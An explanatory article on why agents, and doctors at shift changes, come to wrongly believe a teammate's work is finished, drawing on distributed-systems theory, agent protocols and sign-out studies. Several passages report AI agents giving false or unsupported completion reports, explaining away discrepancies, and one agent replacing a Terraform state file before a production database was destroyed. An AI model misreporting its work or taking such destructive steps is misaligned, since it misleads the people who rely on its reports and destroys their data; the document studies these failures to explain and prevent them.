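# False beliefs about teammates' completed work in agent handoffs

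## What does it mean to be wrong about a teammate's finished work?

Broadly, an agent is a person or program that acts towards a goal. An AI agent is a language model that can use tools. It runs a command, edits a file or searches the web, then looks at the result and chooses its next step. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop".

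A handoff is the transfer of a task, or of responsibility for it, from one agent to another, along with any accompanying report. A nurse makes one at the end of a shift. Some software documentation uses the word more narrowly. In OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs*, a handoff happens when a specialist agent takes control of a conversation, whereas a manager agent that calls specialists as tools keeps ownership of the reply. Both arrangements involve handoffs in the broad sense, because in both an agent continues from work it did not do.

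The manager in such a team, often called the lead agent, divides a task among subagents and combines the results they report back. In Anthropic's research system, the lead agent plans a search, creates subagents that search at the same time, and builds an answer from what they return. Each subagent has its own context window, which is the text a model can take into account at once, so the lead agent gets a condensed result that leaves out the dead ends and failed searches.

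Sometimes a teammate's report on its work is a single word, such as "completed". Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, a manual for running several coding agents together, describes a shared list that marks each task as pending, in progress or completed. When a teammate completes a task, the software releases any task that depended on it, with no action from the user.

### State, report and belief

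In an invented example, a shop keeps 10,000 customer records in an old database table. Agent A's job is to copy them into a new table with a better layout, a task engineers call a migration. Agent B's job is to delete the old table afterwards.

The state of the work is what the new table contains. A's completion claim is its statement that the work is finished, such as a message reading "customer table migrated" or a tick on a task list. B's belief is what B takes as given when it chooses its next step, and for a program, "belief" need not mean more than that. B usually gets its belief from the claim, without looking at the table. A's claim may not match the table, B's belief may not match the claim, and the table may change after both. Two mistakes can also cancel out. If A wrongly reports success and B never reads the message, B correctly leaves the old table alone.

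GitLab, which makes a platform for developing code, describes a real version of this job in its guide *Batched background migrations*. The guide spreads the change over two releases. In the first, developers queue a background job to move the existing rows and arrange for new rows to stay up to date. In the second, they check that the job has finished before they switch the application to the new column and, last, remove the old one. They need the check because, as GitLab warns, the job may still be moving data when the next release goes out.

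### The two errors and what they cost

A false "done" belief is the belief that a teammate finished work that is in fact unfinished, wrong or absent. Suppose agent A has copied 6,000 of 10,000 customer records to a new table. If agent B thinks A has copied them all and deletes the old table, the other 4,000 records are lost unless someone kept a backup. Often the damage is less visible, and work stays undone because everyone who could do it thinks somebody already has. *MAC-Bench* (2026), a test of agent teams on interconnected tasks, includes a software project in which one agent's test revealed that nobody had implemented one of the components. The team's planner then wrote a program that called that component. The team used the reported errors to direct repairs, but the program was still incomplete when the run ended.

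The opposite mistake is a false "not done" belief, where B thinks work is still open after a teammate has finished it. B may then wait for no reason. Anthropic's manual lists this as a known limitation of its agent teams. Teammates sometimes fail to mark finished tasks as completed, which blocks the tasks that depend on them. The manual advises checking whether the work is done and correcting the status by hand.

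Or B may do the work again. In Anthropic's early research system, short and vague instructions led one subagent to study the 2021 car chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. According to Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams*, people without clear roles also end up repeating one another's work, each running their own AIs on the side.

Repeating a finished task can also destroy later work. Suppose A finished the copy and the shop's staff then corrected 200 addresses in the new table. B thinks the copy never happened, so it runs the copy again and puts the old addresses back. The same manual warns of overwrites when two teammates edit the same file.

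Which error does more harm depends on what the agent does next. Wrongly believing that work is done is more dangerous before a deletion, whereas before a payment the greater danger is thinking a bill is still open, because the agent then pays it twice. The same team can make both errors. The manual that describes finished tasks being left unmarked also warns that the lead agent may decide the team is finished before all the tasks are complete. Making agents more suspicious of the word "done" would therefore help prevent false beliefs that work is finished, but would probably make them more likely to treat finished work as unfinished.

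### How the belief goes wrong

The simplest way to be wrong about a teammate's finished work is to believe a false report. For example, A's script stops after 6,000 records, but A announces that the migration is complete. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), an analysis of 20,574 working sessions between developers and coding agents, describes a very similar case. A developer asked an agent to verify, item by item, that a task was complete and the feature worked. The agent answered that 10 of 10 items were in place and the whole chain was functional. The developer's next message was an error showing that the database lacked a column the feature needed. Such reports are not rare. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of the 435 reports they sampled.

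False reports can also understate what an agent can do. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) describes an agent that wrongly reported having no access to something. The rest of the team accepted the claim and stopped trying.

Even without a report, B can wrongly take silence to mean that A finished the work. A may have crashed at record 6,000 and sent nothing, or sent a warning that got lost. In *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity*, Klein, Feltovich and colleagues (2004) found a similar pattern behind many breakdowns in team coordination. One person assumes that a colleague knows something. The colleague doesn't know it, and doesn't know that he ought to, so he doesn't ask. The first person then takes the lack of a question as confirmation that the colleague knows.

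Designers can build the same inference into software. In *The Agent Board*, Hunt, Nguyen and Gill (2026) describe a shared task board for AI agents that marks a delegated task as done when the worker stops, for whatever reason. Of 16 delegations on one live board, three ended in errors, and the board showed all three as done. A worker that failed on its first call to the language model looked the same as one that had completed 31 calls. Sixteen jobs, most of them of one kind, are weak evidence of how often this happens, but they show that a board can present failed work as done without any agent making a false claim. In one of the three cases, the worker produced the document but not the build report and page notes that its instructions required. The agent that had requested the work then described the run to the next worker as "an earlier successful build".

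B may also ignore a true report. Suppose A accurately states that it copied 6,000 records and hit an error, and B deletes the old table anyway. Klein and colleagues explain such failures with a ladder from the psychologist Herbert Clark, in which the recipient of a message must attend to it, perceive its contents, understand them and act on them. B might never open A's message, or might read only the heading. It might read "6,000 records" without knowing that there should be 10,000, or understand all of this and still go on with its original plan. Inferences down the ladder are usually safe, because someone who acts on a message has probably read it, but inferences up the ladder are risky. A can conclude very little about what B now believes from having sent the message.

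*STALE* (2026) found that a language model can recognize that a memory is outdated and still fail to apply the updated one. The benchmark consists of 400 scenarios in which something an AI assistant remembers about its user is no longer true.

A report can also be true when B receives and believes it, then become outdated. Say A finishes at noon with all 10,000 records in place. The shop's software is still writing to the old table, and 40 new customers sign up before B deletes it at three o'clock. B's belief was correct when B formed it. GitLab's instruction to keep new rows up to date during a migration prevents this problem. Klein and colleagues describe a flight from Dallas to Miami on which the same thing happened to a dispatcher. He saw thunderstorms ahead, arranged a new route with the captain and air traffic control, and turned to the 30 or so other planes in his charge. The next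 control centre rejected the new route and put the plane back on the old one. The captain assumed that the centre knew about the weather, and the dispatcher didn't know that the route had been changed back. The plane circled south of the storms until it ran low on fuel, and the crew then flew through them.

Written records go out of date in the same way. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS*, the developer Alexey Grigorev describes letting Claude clean up duplicate resources with Terraform, a tool that builds servers and databases from a written description and records what it has built in a file. The agent had replaced the current file with an older one without his noticing. Grigorev still believed the clean-up covered only the new duplicates when the destroy command took down his live system. The command deleted a database with two and a half years of records,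 which Amazon's support staff helped restore within about a day, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers production setup including its database and snapshots*.

An agent can follow an outdated conclusion even when it has the evidence to work out the right one. In *The Delegation Danger Band*, Hu and Ramachandran (2026) gave small language models, acting as subagents, all the evidence they needed to solve a task, plus a conclusion that the parent agent had since replaced. When the models had no newer note, they followed the old conclusion in 69% to 97% of cases. When they were also given the current conclusion, the larger models in the set, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, hardly ever chose the old one. These models are far smaller than the ones behind current products, so the percentages may not apply to those products. But the comparison suggests that a stale report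 is most dangerous when it is the only report B has.

The last route is a word that means different things to each side, which can mislead B even when nothing has changed and nobody has been inattentive. Suppose A says that the migration is "done". If A means written, the script exists but no records have moved. If A means tested, the script has worked on a practice database but the shop's new table is still empty. If A means merged, the script is in the shared code but may not have been run yet. If A means deployed, the copy may have started but be only 42% complete. In every one of these cases, B loses data if it takes "done" to mean "safe to delete the old table" and deletes it.

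Yang and colleagues found several real examples. One agent merged a set of changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result to a shared repository and reported "Done". But the changes were meant for a pull request (a proposal to add changes to a project) that tracked a branch in a different repository, so they had not reached it. Another agent reported that a fix was "already on that PR", but the pull request had merged over an hour before the fix existed. A third announced that the live service was "deployed and healthy", based on a health result for an older version.

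"Done" can also include steps that are not work on the product. *Work Agents* (2026) describes a correct forecast that cannot take effect because a required approval is missing. People also misunderstand much simpler words. Klein once asked an associate to send a colleague the "presentation" he had given in Scotland, so that the colleague could repeat it in Vienna. She sent the slides, but Klein had also meant the handouts for an exercise, which were in a separate file. He discovered the omission the day before the colleague was due to leave.

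### Why nobody has to lie

A lie requires a speaker who thinks the statement is untrue. Of these routes, only the false report can involve a lie, and it can also be an honest mistake. For example, A's script might count the records it tried to copy instead of the ones that arrived. If the script prints 10,000 when fewer arrived, A could pass that number on in good faith.

Yang and colleagues open with a similar case. An agent set out to repair a database with missing tables, added code to create them, and reported that this ensured the tables would exist. The agent had really made the edit, but the routine discarded every instruction it received because each began with a comment. The agent discovered this only after the user had run into the same errors and challenged it. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026), a study of how models work with the software around them, describes cases that are harder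 to judge. The agents stated in their closing reports that they had verified every requirement. In three cases, the agent had noticed a discrepancy and explained it away, for instance as a fault in its own test. That reasoning was poor, and perhaps convenient, but the agent may well have believed its own explanation.

True statements can also mislead. In a flight simulation that Klein and colleagues describe, a captain who suspected a fuel leak in one wing asked the first officer, who was flying, whether he was having any trouble. The officer said "No". The plane was handling badly, but he was managing to keep it level and assumed the others knew about the leak. The crew took another ten minutes to establish that they were losing fuel. *Beyond Perfect Teammates* (2026) tests AI agents with such answers. Some simulated colleagues give replies that are true but insufficient, and others answer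 about the wrong place or time. For example, a colleague reports a failed clearance in April when the decision depends on March, and an agent that misses the mismatch rejects the only eligible candidate.

An honest error about a teammate's work can look the same as deceit to an outside reader. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* reports that some agents listed files as "not provided" in their final documents when a colleague in their directory, whom they had never contacted, had those files. One of the files was an expert report in an antitrust case. The study concludes that distinguishing such a claim from deliberate deception requires an audit of the logs.

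## Can acknowledgements make two parties certain that work is done?

An acknowledgement is a message confirming that an earlier message arrived or that the recipient acted on it. Asking for one can help prevent false beliefs about a teammate's work that arise because a message was lost or went unread. Network designers worked out decades ago that when a channel can lose messages, acknowledgements can make each of two parties very confident, but no number of them can provide the complete mutual certainty that some kinds of joint action require.

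### The Two Generals' Problem

*Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) describes the standard illustration, a puzzle in which two divisions of an army are camped on hilltops above an enemy-held valley. They will win if they attack at the same time, but a division that attacks alone will lose. The generals start without a plan, and neither will attack without being sure that the other will too. They can communicate only through a messenger, who needs an hour to cross and may get lost or be captured.

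Suppose the eastern general writes "Let's attack at dawn" and the message arrives. The eastern general can't know that it did, so the western general sends an acknowledgement. That arrives too, but the western general can't know that it did, and knows the eastern general won't attack without it. So the eastern general acknowledges the acknowledgement, and the same problem repeats. Even if they exchange messages all night and every one arrives, neither general can safely attack.

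A cleverer exchange wouldn't help either, and the proof is short:

1. Suppose some protocol (a fixed set of rules for what each general sends and does) leads to attacks and guarantees that neither general ever attacks alone. Of all the nights on which such protocols lead to an attack, pick one with the fewest delivered messages.
2. That number isn't zero, because generals who have no plan and hear nothing don't attack.
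3. Replay the night, but let the enemy capture the messenger carrying the last of those messages, and every messenger after that. The general who sent it notices no difference, since nothing more reached that hilltop on the original night either. Following the same rules, this general attacks.
4. The protocol guarantees that nobody attacks alone, so the other general must attack as well, without the last message.
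5. The two have now attacked together with one message fewer than the minimum. That is a contradiction, so no such protocol exists.

Even if the generals don't have to attack simultaneously, Halpern and Moses show that no protocol can guarantee that if one attacks, the other eventually will. A protocol can make this highly probable, though. If the enemy catches one messenger in ten, independently, the chance of catching all three messengers carrying the same message is one in a thousand.

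The problem affects a handoff only when each side's action depends on the other's. In the migration example, B may delete the old table only if A has copied the records, but A can copy them whatever B does. B only needs to receive one true message from A. A may never find out that B received it, and doesn't need to. But if the shop's website and its warehouse had to switch to the new table together, so that the website didn't write orders to a table the warehouse wasn't using, each would need assurance about the other, as the generals do.

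### Common knowledge

Halpern and Moses explain the impossibility in terms of what the parties know about each other's knowledge. Let p be a fact, such as "the copy is finished". E(p) means that everyone in the group knows p. E²(p) means that everyone knows that everyone knows p, and E³(p) adds another layer. The group has common knowledge of p, written C(p), when all of these hold without end:

C(p) = E(p) and E²(p) and E³(p) and so on.

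Here, an agent can believe something false but can know only what is true. When A's message about the copy arrives, both agents know p. When B's acknowledgement arrives, A also knows that B knows p, but B doesn't know that A knows this. Each delivered message adds at most one layer of knowledge, and common knowledge requires infinitely many layers.

The layers change what people are able to do. In a puzzle that Halpern and Moses discuss, some children have been playing, and two of them, Alice and Bob, have mud on their foreheads. Each child sees everyone's forehead except their own. Their father announces that at least one child is muddy, which they can all see already, and asks whether anyone can prove that they are muddy. Everyone says no. He asks again, and Alice and Bob both say yes. Alice has reasoned that if she were clean, Bob would have seen no mud on anyone else and would have answered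 yes the first time. She couldn't have reasoned this way before the announcement, because she didn't know whether Bob knew that there was any mud. Telling each child the same thing privately would not have helped.

A shared task board works more like the public announcement. Halpern and Moses note that when processors share one memory and base their knowledge on its contents, the layers of knowledge reduce to one. But the team then has common knowledge only of what the board shows. If the board wrongly marks the copy as done, everyone can know that everyone has seen the mark while the records are still missing. AI agents that look at the board at different times don't have common knowledge even of what it shows.

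Halpern and Moses prove that any protocol that guarantees a joint attack makes the attack common knowledge when it happens. They also prove that if a channel can stop delivering at any time, a fact is common knowledge only if it would have been common knowledge had no messages arrived. Messages on such a channel therefore can't create common knowledge, so the generals can't use them to guarantee a joint attack. A shared clock can create common knowledge, because at five o'clock everyone who can see the clock has common knowledge that it is five. Even if a channel eventually delivers every message, it can never become common knowledge that a message has been delivered if there is no maximum delay, according to *A computer scientist looks at game theory*.

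Even a tiny uncertainty about delivery time is enough to prevent common knowledge. In another of Halpern and Moses's examples, a message from R2 to D2 arrives either at once or after exactly ε seconds, and both know this. R2 must wait ε seconds to be sure that D2 has it. D2 doesn't know when R2 sent the message, so it must wait ε seconds after receiving it to be sure that R2 knows it arrived. Each further level of "R2 knows that D2 knows" takes another ε seconds, and common knowledge requires infinitely many levels. If the delay were always exactly ε, the two would have common knowledge after ε seconds.

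People and computers still coordinate, usually because they don't need full common knowledge. Many tasks only require everyone to act within a short time of each other, and Halpern and Moses define a weaker kind of common knowledge that suffices for those. Another option is to accept being briefly wrong. If R2 treats the message as common knowledge as soon as it sends it, R2 is mistaken for at most ε seconds, and then the belief becomes true. Halpern and Moses compare this to databases spread over several sites, which record a transaction at slightly different times and have a "window of vulnerability" in between. A false "done" belief this short does no harm unless somebody takes an irreversible step during the window.

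### What a timeout leaves open

Suppose a lead agent asks a payments agent to pay a $500 invoice and waits 30 seconds for a reply. None comes. At least four different things could have happened:

| What happened | Is the invoice paid? | Result of sending the request again |
|---|---|---|
| The request got lost | No | One payment |
| The payments agent crashed before paying | No | One payment |
| The payments agent crashed after paying | Yes | Two payments |
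| The reply got lost | Yes | Two payments |

The lead agent can't tell these cases apart, because in each one it receives no reply. The payments agent may also just be slow. *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark) points out that an apparent crash may be only a lost or late acknowledgement, in which case the repeated request is a duplicate.

If the lead agent never retries, the payment happens once or not at all, which engineers call at-most-once execution. If it retries until a reply arrives, the payment happens one or more times, provided that the payments agent eventually recovers and a reply gets through. Engineers call this at-least-once execution. No rule for reacting to silence can guarantee exactly one payment, because the lead agent would have to retry only when the invoice is unpaid, and it observes the same silence whether or not the invoice has been paid.

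The payments agent faces the same choice when it restarts after a crash. Suppose it pays bills and logs the payments in separate steps. With at-most-once execution, it writes "paid" first, so if it crashes before paying, it will later read the log and wrongly believe that the bill is settled. With at-least-once execution, it pays first, so if it crashes before writing to the log, it will find no entry, wrongly believe that the bill is unpaid, and pay again.

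The usual solution is to make the repeat harmless. An idempotent action has the same effect when done twice as when done once. "Set the customer's address to 12 Mill Lane" is idempotent, and "pay $500" is not. But a designer can make the payment behave as if it were, by giving the request an identifier:

1. Before its first attempt, the lead agent creates an identifier for this payment, such as "invoice-4471", and uses the same one on every retry.
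2. The payments agent looks the identifier up in its records before paying.
3. If it finds nothing, it pays, and stores the identifier and the result in the same indivisible step as the payment.
4. If it finds the identifier, it pays nothing and sends back the stored result.

The lead agent can now retry without knowing why it got no reply. If the request got lost or the payments agent crashed before paying, the retry makes the payment. If the payment had already gone through, the retry only fetches the missing reply.

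A retry with a new identifier looks like a new bill, and so does a request from a replacement agent that never learned the old one. The indivisible step is also hard to arrange when a bank moves the money, because the payments agent can't update its own database and the bank's together. The bank then has to recognize the identifier too. Idempotence also doesn't protect changes that others make between the two runs. Copying the shop's records a second time would still overwrite the staff's address corrections.

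### A delivery receipt is not proof of work

If the reply does arrive, what it shows depends on which part of the system sent it. Saltzer and colleagues address this in their end-to-end argument, using the main example of a program that copies a file from a disk on one computer to a disk on another. The program reads the file, the network splits it into packets and carries them across, and a program at the other end writes the data to disk. The disk may return bad data, software may make a mistake while copying data within memory, the network may lose or alter packets, or either computer may crash partway.

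A perfectly reliable network removes only the packet errors, so Saltzer and colleagues recommend checking the whole job. The sending computer has a checksum for the file, a short value calculated from the file's contents. After the transfer, the receiving computer reads its copy back from the disk, recalculates the checksum and sends the result to the sender. If the two values match, the transfer has succeeded; otherwise, the program starts again.

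The same paper describes a case from MIT. A network there verified packets each time they crossed from one gateway to the next, and programmers took this to mean that transmission was reliable. But nothing protected the data while it was inside a gateway. One gateway developed a fault that swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes it copied between its buffers. Many of an operating system's source files passed through it repeatedly, and some were corrupted even though every link had passed its check. The owners had to correct those files by hand from old printouts.

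Saltzer and colleagues apply the same reasoning to acknowledgements. The ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, returned a notice whenever it delivered a message. The notice was never very helpful to applications, because the work could still fail after the request arrived. The sender wants a reply of "I did it" or "I didn't", and only the application at the other end can send that reply.

Lower-level checks can't replace the one at the end, but they still make transfers faster. In a network that loses one packet in a hundred, a file of 100 packets arrives whole about 37% of the time, and a file of 1,000 packets almost never does. Without some repair along the way, the program would keep starting the transfer over.

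The file-transfer program gets a value that depends on the contents of the finished copy and that it can compare with its own, which is better evidence than "I did it". Comparing the values is a simple postcondition check, a test of whether the expected result of the work is in place. Similarly, in the migration, A could report the number of records it finds in the new table and a checksum of their contents, and B could compare both with the old table before deleting it.

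### When several parties must all finish

Sometimes one agent's work should take effect only if another's does too, as when the shop's website and warehouse must both switch to the new table. For such cases, Saltzer and colleagues point to two-phase commit, which they call a sophisticated form of end-to-end acknowledgement.

One component acts as coordinator. In the first phase, it asks the website and the warehouse to prepare. Each does everything short of switching, writes enough in a crash-proof log to either finish or undo the change, and votes yes or no. Once either has voted yes, it can no longer back out alone. In the second phase, if both voted yes, the coordinator records the decision to switch and tells them to do so. If either voted no, or a vote doesn't arrive in time, it tells them to undo their preparations. Each sends an acknowledgement after carrying out the instruction.

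The protocol can stall if the coordinator fails between the phases. Suppose the website has voted yes and then hears nothing. It can't switch, because the warehouse may have voted no. It can't back out either, because the warehouse may have received the instruction to switch and done so. So it waits, keeping the affected records locked. It can ask the warehouse what happened, but if the warehouse has crashed too, the website can't tell whether the warehouse switched before crashing. If the coordinator never recovers, a person may have to intervene.

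Two-phase commit is consistent with the Two Generals result. It only ensures that the website and the warehouse don't settle on opposite decisions. They may still switch at different moments, and lost messages can keep one of them waiting indefinitely. The website avoids both errors because it assumes neither that the switch has happened nor that it hasn't, but work stops while it waits. The method also depends on actions that a component can prepare and then undo. Databases support this well, but an AI agent that has emailed a customer can't take the email back.

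### What "completed" certifies

Agent2Agent (A2A) is an open standard for delegating tasks between AI agents, which may come from different companies. Google published it in April 2025, and version 1.0 became final in March 2026, according to the developer guide *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026). The standard treats the other agent as opaque. The delegating agent, called the client, sees a task identifier, a status and any outputs, but not the other agent's tools, memory or plans.

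A2A Protocol's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* distinguishes receipt from completion, as Saltzer and colleagues would want. A task is "submitted" when it "has been successfully submitted and acknowledged", and "completed" when it "has finished successfully". Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a reference for the same definitions, uses the same wording. A "completed" status is therefore a claim that the work is done, but the definition names no test that the work must pass first, and the agent that did the work sets the status itself.

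The sample code in Ghumare's guide reports a task as completed without checking the result. The program calls the underlying agent, wraps whatever text it returns as the task's output, and then sends the status "completed" with the message "Done!". It would send the same status if the text were "I could copy only 6,000 of the records". The code is only a demonstration, and a developer could add a check before the last step, but the definition of "completed" doesn't require one.

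Other parts of the specification also make it easy to see a task's status without seeing the work. A task must have a status, but its list of outputs is optional. When a client requests a list of tasks, the reply omits their outputs unless the client asks for them. The specification also says that clients must not rely on messages for critical information, because a client that disconnects and reconnects may miss some. An agent could therefore mention a problem in a progress message that the client never receives, and the client would later see only the status "completed".

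The problems with timeouts reappear here. Under the specification, sending a message "MAY be idempotent", and agents may use the identifier that the sender gives each message to detect duplicates. Neither is required, so a client can't assume that a retry is safe unless it knows how the particular agent behaves. The receiving agent generates the identifier for a new task, so if its reply is lost, the client may have a task running that it can't identify. Version 1.0 helps by letting clients list their tasks. Ghumare notes that before this, a client that had lost its task identifiers had lost the work.

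An agent must try at least once to deliver each notification, but it may give up after repeated failures, and it may send duplicates. A client that asks about the task directly may get a "task not found" error. This can mean that the identifier is invalid or that the agent finished the task and later deleted the record, so the error doesn't show that the work is unfinished.

A false "completed" is also hard to correct. A2A Protocol's *Life of a Task* says that a task in a final state can't restart and that any refinement must begin a new interaction. If a client discovers that 4,000 records are missing, the repair becomes another task and the original stays "completed". An agent that reads only the original entry will wrongly conclude that the first task processed every record.

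The word "completed" doesn't have the same meaning in every protocol. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting AI agents to tools. The Agentic AI Foundation explains that in the July 2026 version, a task still counts as completed when the tool returns a result marked as an error. Documentation for MCP's C# software kit likewise reserves "failed" for errors in the protocol's own request mechanism. Earlier MCP documentation put tool errors under "failed". So if a tool finds that the new table doesn't exist and returns an error, the current version can report a completed task where the older one reported a failure. The new rule makes sense if "completed" means that the call ran to its end and produced an answer, but a lead agent that looks only at the status will mistake the error for success.

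### When the component that answers is wrong

In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026) argue that much of this theory carries over to teams of language models. Like the computers in a distributed system, the agents in a team work from local information, communicate by messages, act at the same time and sometimes fail. The researchers gave teams of one to five agents coding projects with 20 subtasks each, using Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2. In some runs they assigned the subtasks in advance, and in others the agents chose their own.

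In the teams that chose their own work, agents edited the same file at the same time and silently overwrote each other, replaced files that a teammate had finished in an earlier round, or started on a subtask before anyone had written the code it depended on. These teams had a median of 19 failed tests while working, against 4 for teams with assigned work. The results fit the predictions from distributed computing, but they are only indirect evidence about false beliefs. An agent may rewrite a finished file because it doesn't know the file is finished or because it dislikes what the teammate wrote, and overwrite counts don't distinguish these cases.

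Mieczkowski and colleagues also name two limits of the comparison with distributed systems. Agents communicate in ordinary language, which is open to interpretation. Their failures can also concern meaning, whereas models of distributed systems often assume a short list of well-defined faults.

This second difference is more serious for completion claims. The methods described above mostly guard against components that crash or messages that disappear, and they assume that a component that answers reports its state correctly. Two-phase commit fails if the warehouse votes yes without having prepared. A request identifier prevents a second payment, but if the payments agent stored "paid" after a payment that never went through, every retry will return the same false answer. The file checksum works only if the receiver reads the file back from its disk. If the sender had included the checksum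 with the file, a faulty program could return it without reading the file.

Some methods drop this assumption and allow for Byzantine faults, in which a component may behave in any way, including giving different answers to different components. Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease, who named the problem in 1982, showed why three components can't reliably reach agreement when one of them is faulty. Suppose the coordinator tells the website to switch, but the warehouse reports that the coordinator told it not to. Either the coordinator gave two different orders or the warehouse is misreporting, and the website can't tell which. In general, a group needs at least 3f + 1 members to reach agreement when f of them may be faulty, so it needs four members to handle one fault and seven to handle two. Unforgeable signatures relax this requirement, because the warehouse would then have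 to show the order it received. But the members still need extra rounds of messages to compare what they received.

Applying this to AI agents would take a lot of extra computation, since several agents would have to do or examine the same work, and the guarantee might still not hold. It holds only if the number of members that fail together stays within a limit, and four copies of one model that read the same misleading log could all conclude that the script copied 10,000 records. Answers in ordinary language are also hard to compare, because two correct reports may be worded very differently.

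Even when agents agree, what they agree on may be false. When the coordinator is faulty, a Byzantine protocol ensures only that the non-faulty components all settle on the same order. Similarly, a team of agents could agree on what A reported and all be wrong about the new table. At least one of them has to look at the records to find out whether the copy is complete.

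## How do people taking over a shift come to be wrong about finished work?

Someone who takes over a shift usually can't check everything the last shift did. A doctor who starts work at 6 pm may be responsible for dozens of patients she has never met, and may get a call from a nurse about one of them before she has opened any records. She relies on the sign-out, a handoff between doctors at a change of shift that usually consists of a short conversation and a written sheet.

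A five-day hospital stay involves 15 sign-outs, according to *For Residents, by Residents* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2021). In teaching hospitals, many of the doctors who give and receive them are residents, who have qualified but are still training in a specialty. US hospitals call first-year residents interns.

### What a sign-out contains

Chen and colleagues designed a sheet for their own hospital. Each patient's entry gives the diagnosis, admission date, doctor to contact and code status (whether staff should attempt resuscitation if the patient's heart stops). It also has a rating of how ill the patient is, a summary of at most 500 characters and a list of tasks. The hospital's previous electronic sheet filled 40 to 60 printed pages for the night team, yet had no place for the plan of care or the remaining tasks.

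Tasks make up a small part of what doctors tell each other at handoff. Huber, Moyano and Blondon (2024), in *Secondary analysis of hand-offs in internal medicine using the I-PASS mnemonic*, analysed a simulation in which 30 doctors in Geneva took over four patients, answered calls from a nurse and then signed out to a colleague. About 73% of the information they passed on was background about the patient, and 14% concerned actions. Three senior doctors wrote a model sign-out for the same cases with similar proportions, but the 30 doctors left out almost half of its items on average.

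"Done" is as ambiguous on a hospital ward as it is in software. For a blood test, it can mean that a doctor has ordered the test, a nurse has taken the sample, the laboratory has analysed it, or somebody has read the result and acted on it. A night doctor who assumes a colleague has already acted on the result won't look for it.

### Tasks and results that nobody mentions

For *Communication failures in patient sign-out and suggestions for improvement*, Arora, Johnson and colleagues (2005) interviewed 26 interns at the University of Chicago who were caring for 82 patients. They asked whether anything bad had happened, or almost happened, because of a poor sign-out on the previous shift. The interns described 25 incidents, plus another 21 that were the worst they had experienced in the past year.

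Many of the 25 incidents arose because the departing doctor left something out, such as an active medical problem, a medication or a test whose result was still pending. Others arose from the way the sign-out was done, for instance because the two doctors never met or one couldn't read the other's handwriting. In 21 of the 25, the intern was unsure about a decision as a result. Some felt they were starting from scratch on a problem the day team had already investigated, and a few ordered tests or procedures again.

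An intern who is unsure whether a scan took place can open the chart, ask the patient or call a colleague, and interns did something like this in nearly half of the incidents. But an intern who wrongly believes the scan took place has no reason to check, and no problem to report to an interviewer the next morning. Studies that ask doctors about problems they noticed will therefore tend to miss false "done" beliefs until one causes visible harm.

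Horwitz, Moin and Krumholz (2008), in *Consequences of inadequate sign-out for patient care*, relied less on memory. They recorded more than 500 sign-outs at a Yale teaching hospital, collected the written sheets, and asked the doctors afterwards what had gone wrong, so they could compare each complaint with what the departing doctor had said. The sign-outs covered 319 patients over 12 days, and the doctors reported 24 problems, according to Medical Xpress' *Study takes a closer look at safety gaps during patient 'sign out'* (2008).

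Some of those problems delayed a patient's care or led to the wrong care. Many others wasted the doctors' time, because the doctors repeated work that the patient's main team had already done or had to find out what that team had done. This is the best direct evidence from hospitals that finished work can look unfinished to the next shift. But there were only 24 problems, and the researchers depended on the doctors to notice them.

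Contemporary OB/GYN's *Sign-out inadequacies during transfers really do endanger patients* lists the omissions behind most of the problems. Sometimes the day team had run a test but hadn't asked the night doctor to follow up the result, so an abnormal result could go unnoticed. Sometimes the departing doctor assigned only half of a job, as when an intern had instructions to stop a patient's insulin drip but none on which insulin injections to start in its place.

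The person giving the sign-out may not know the state of the work either. On one of the Yale tapes, a doctor says of a neck scan, "I guess it got done today", and adds that no result has appeared in the computer. When the colleague asks whether the scan needs follow-up, the doctor says it probably won't change anything that night. The guess did no harm because the doctor presented it as a guess, but it could easily have become "neck scan: done" on a printed list.

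A result can also reach the right computer without anyone reading it. Arora and colleagues cite an emergency department where the laboratory stopped phoning in urgent results and reported them only electronically. Staff never checked 45% of these results. The laboratory's records would have correctly shown that its part of the work was finished, but patients got no benefit from results that no doctor had read.

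Information can be lost at every additional handoff. At the Yale hospital, many day teams signed out to an intern on call, who signed the same patients out again to a night doctor a few hours later. In 46 of 211 second sign-outs, the intern left out or misstated something important from the first. By then the day team had gone home, so the night doctor couldn't easily ask them about their work.

Doctors think they are usually told about their tasks. Babu, Nahed and Heary (2012), in *Investigating the Scope of Resident Patient Care Handoffs within Neurosurgery*, surveyed 449 neurosurgery residents in the United States. Of these, 57% said the sign-outs they received always outlined the tasks they were supposed to do, and another 34% said they usually did. These figures are probably too high, because a resident who never learns of a task can't count it as missing.

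### Sheets that go out of date

Even a sheet that is correct at 6 pm can become wrong later. In *Half-life of a printed handoff document*, Rosenbluth, Jacolbia and colleagues (2015) estimated how quickly this happens. They chose 100 adult patients who were in their San Francisco hospital on a random day in 2014. They then reviewed 1,563 of the patients' orders from a 24-hour period, looking for changes to medications, diet, location or code status that would have made a sheet printed earlier inaccurate.

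Half of the patients would have at least one outdated entry by 6 hours into the night shift and by 3.3 hours into the day shift. Over 24 hours, 92% of the patients had at least one change.

Staff wrote a relevant order for 59% of patients during the 12-hour night, so 41% of the entries on the sheets would still have been correct in the morning. If the entries had followed radioactive decay, as the term "half-life" suggests, only a quarter would have been correct after two half-lives. A doctor covering 20 patients would have about 10 outdated entries after six hours and 12 by the end of the shift.

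Rosenbluth and colleagues didn't examine real sheets or track tasks, and their numbers come from a single day at one hospital. About 90% of the orders concerned medication, and many dose changes wouldn't alter the list of finished and unfinished work. The half-life therefore estimates how soon something on the sheet is likely to be wrong, and the half-life of a task list could be longer or shorter.

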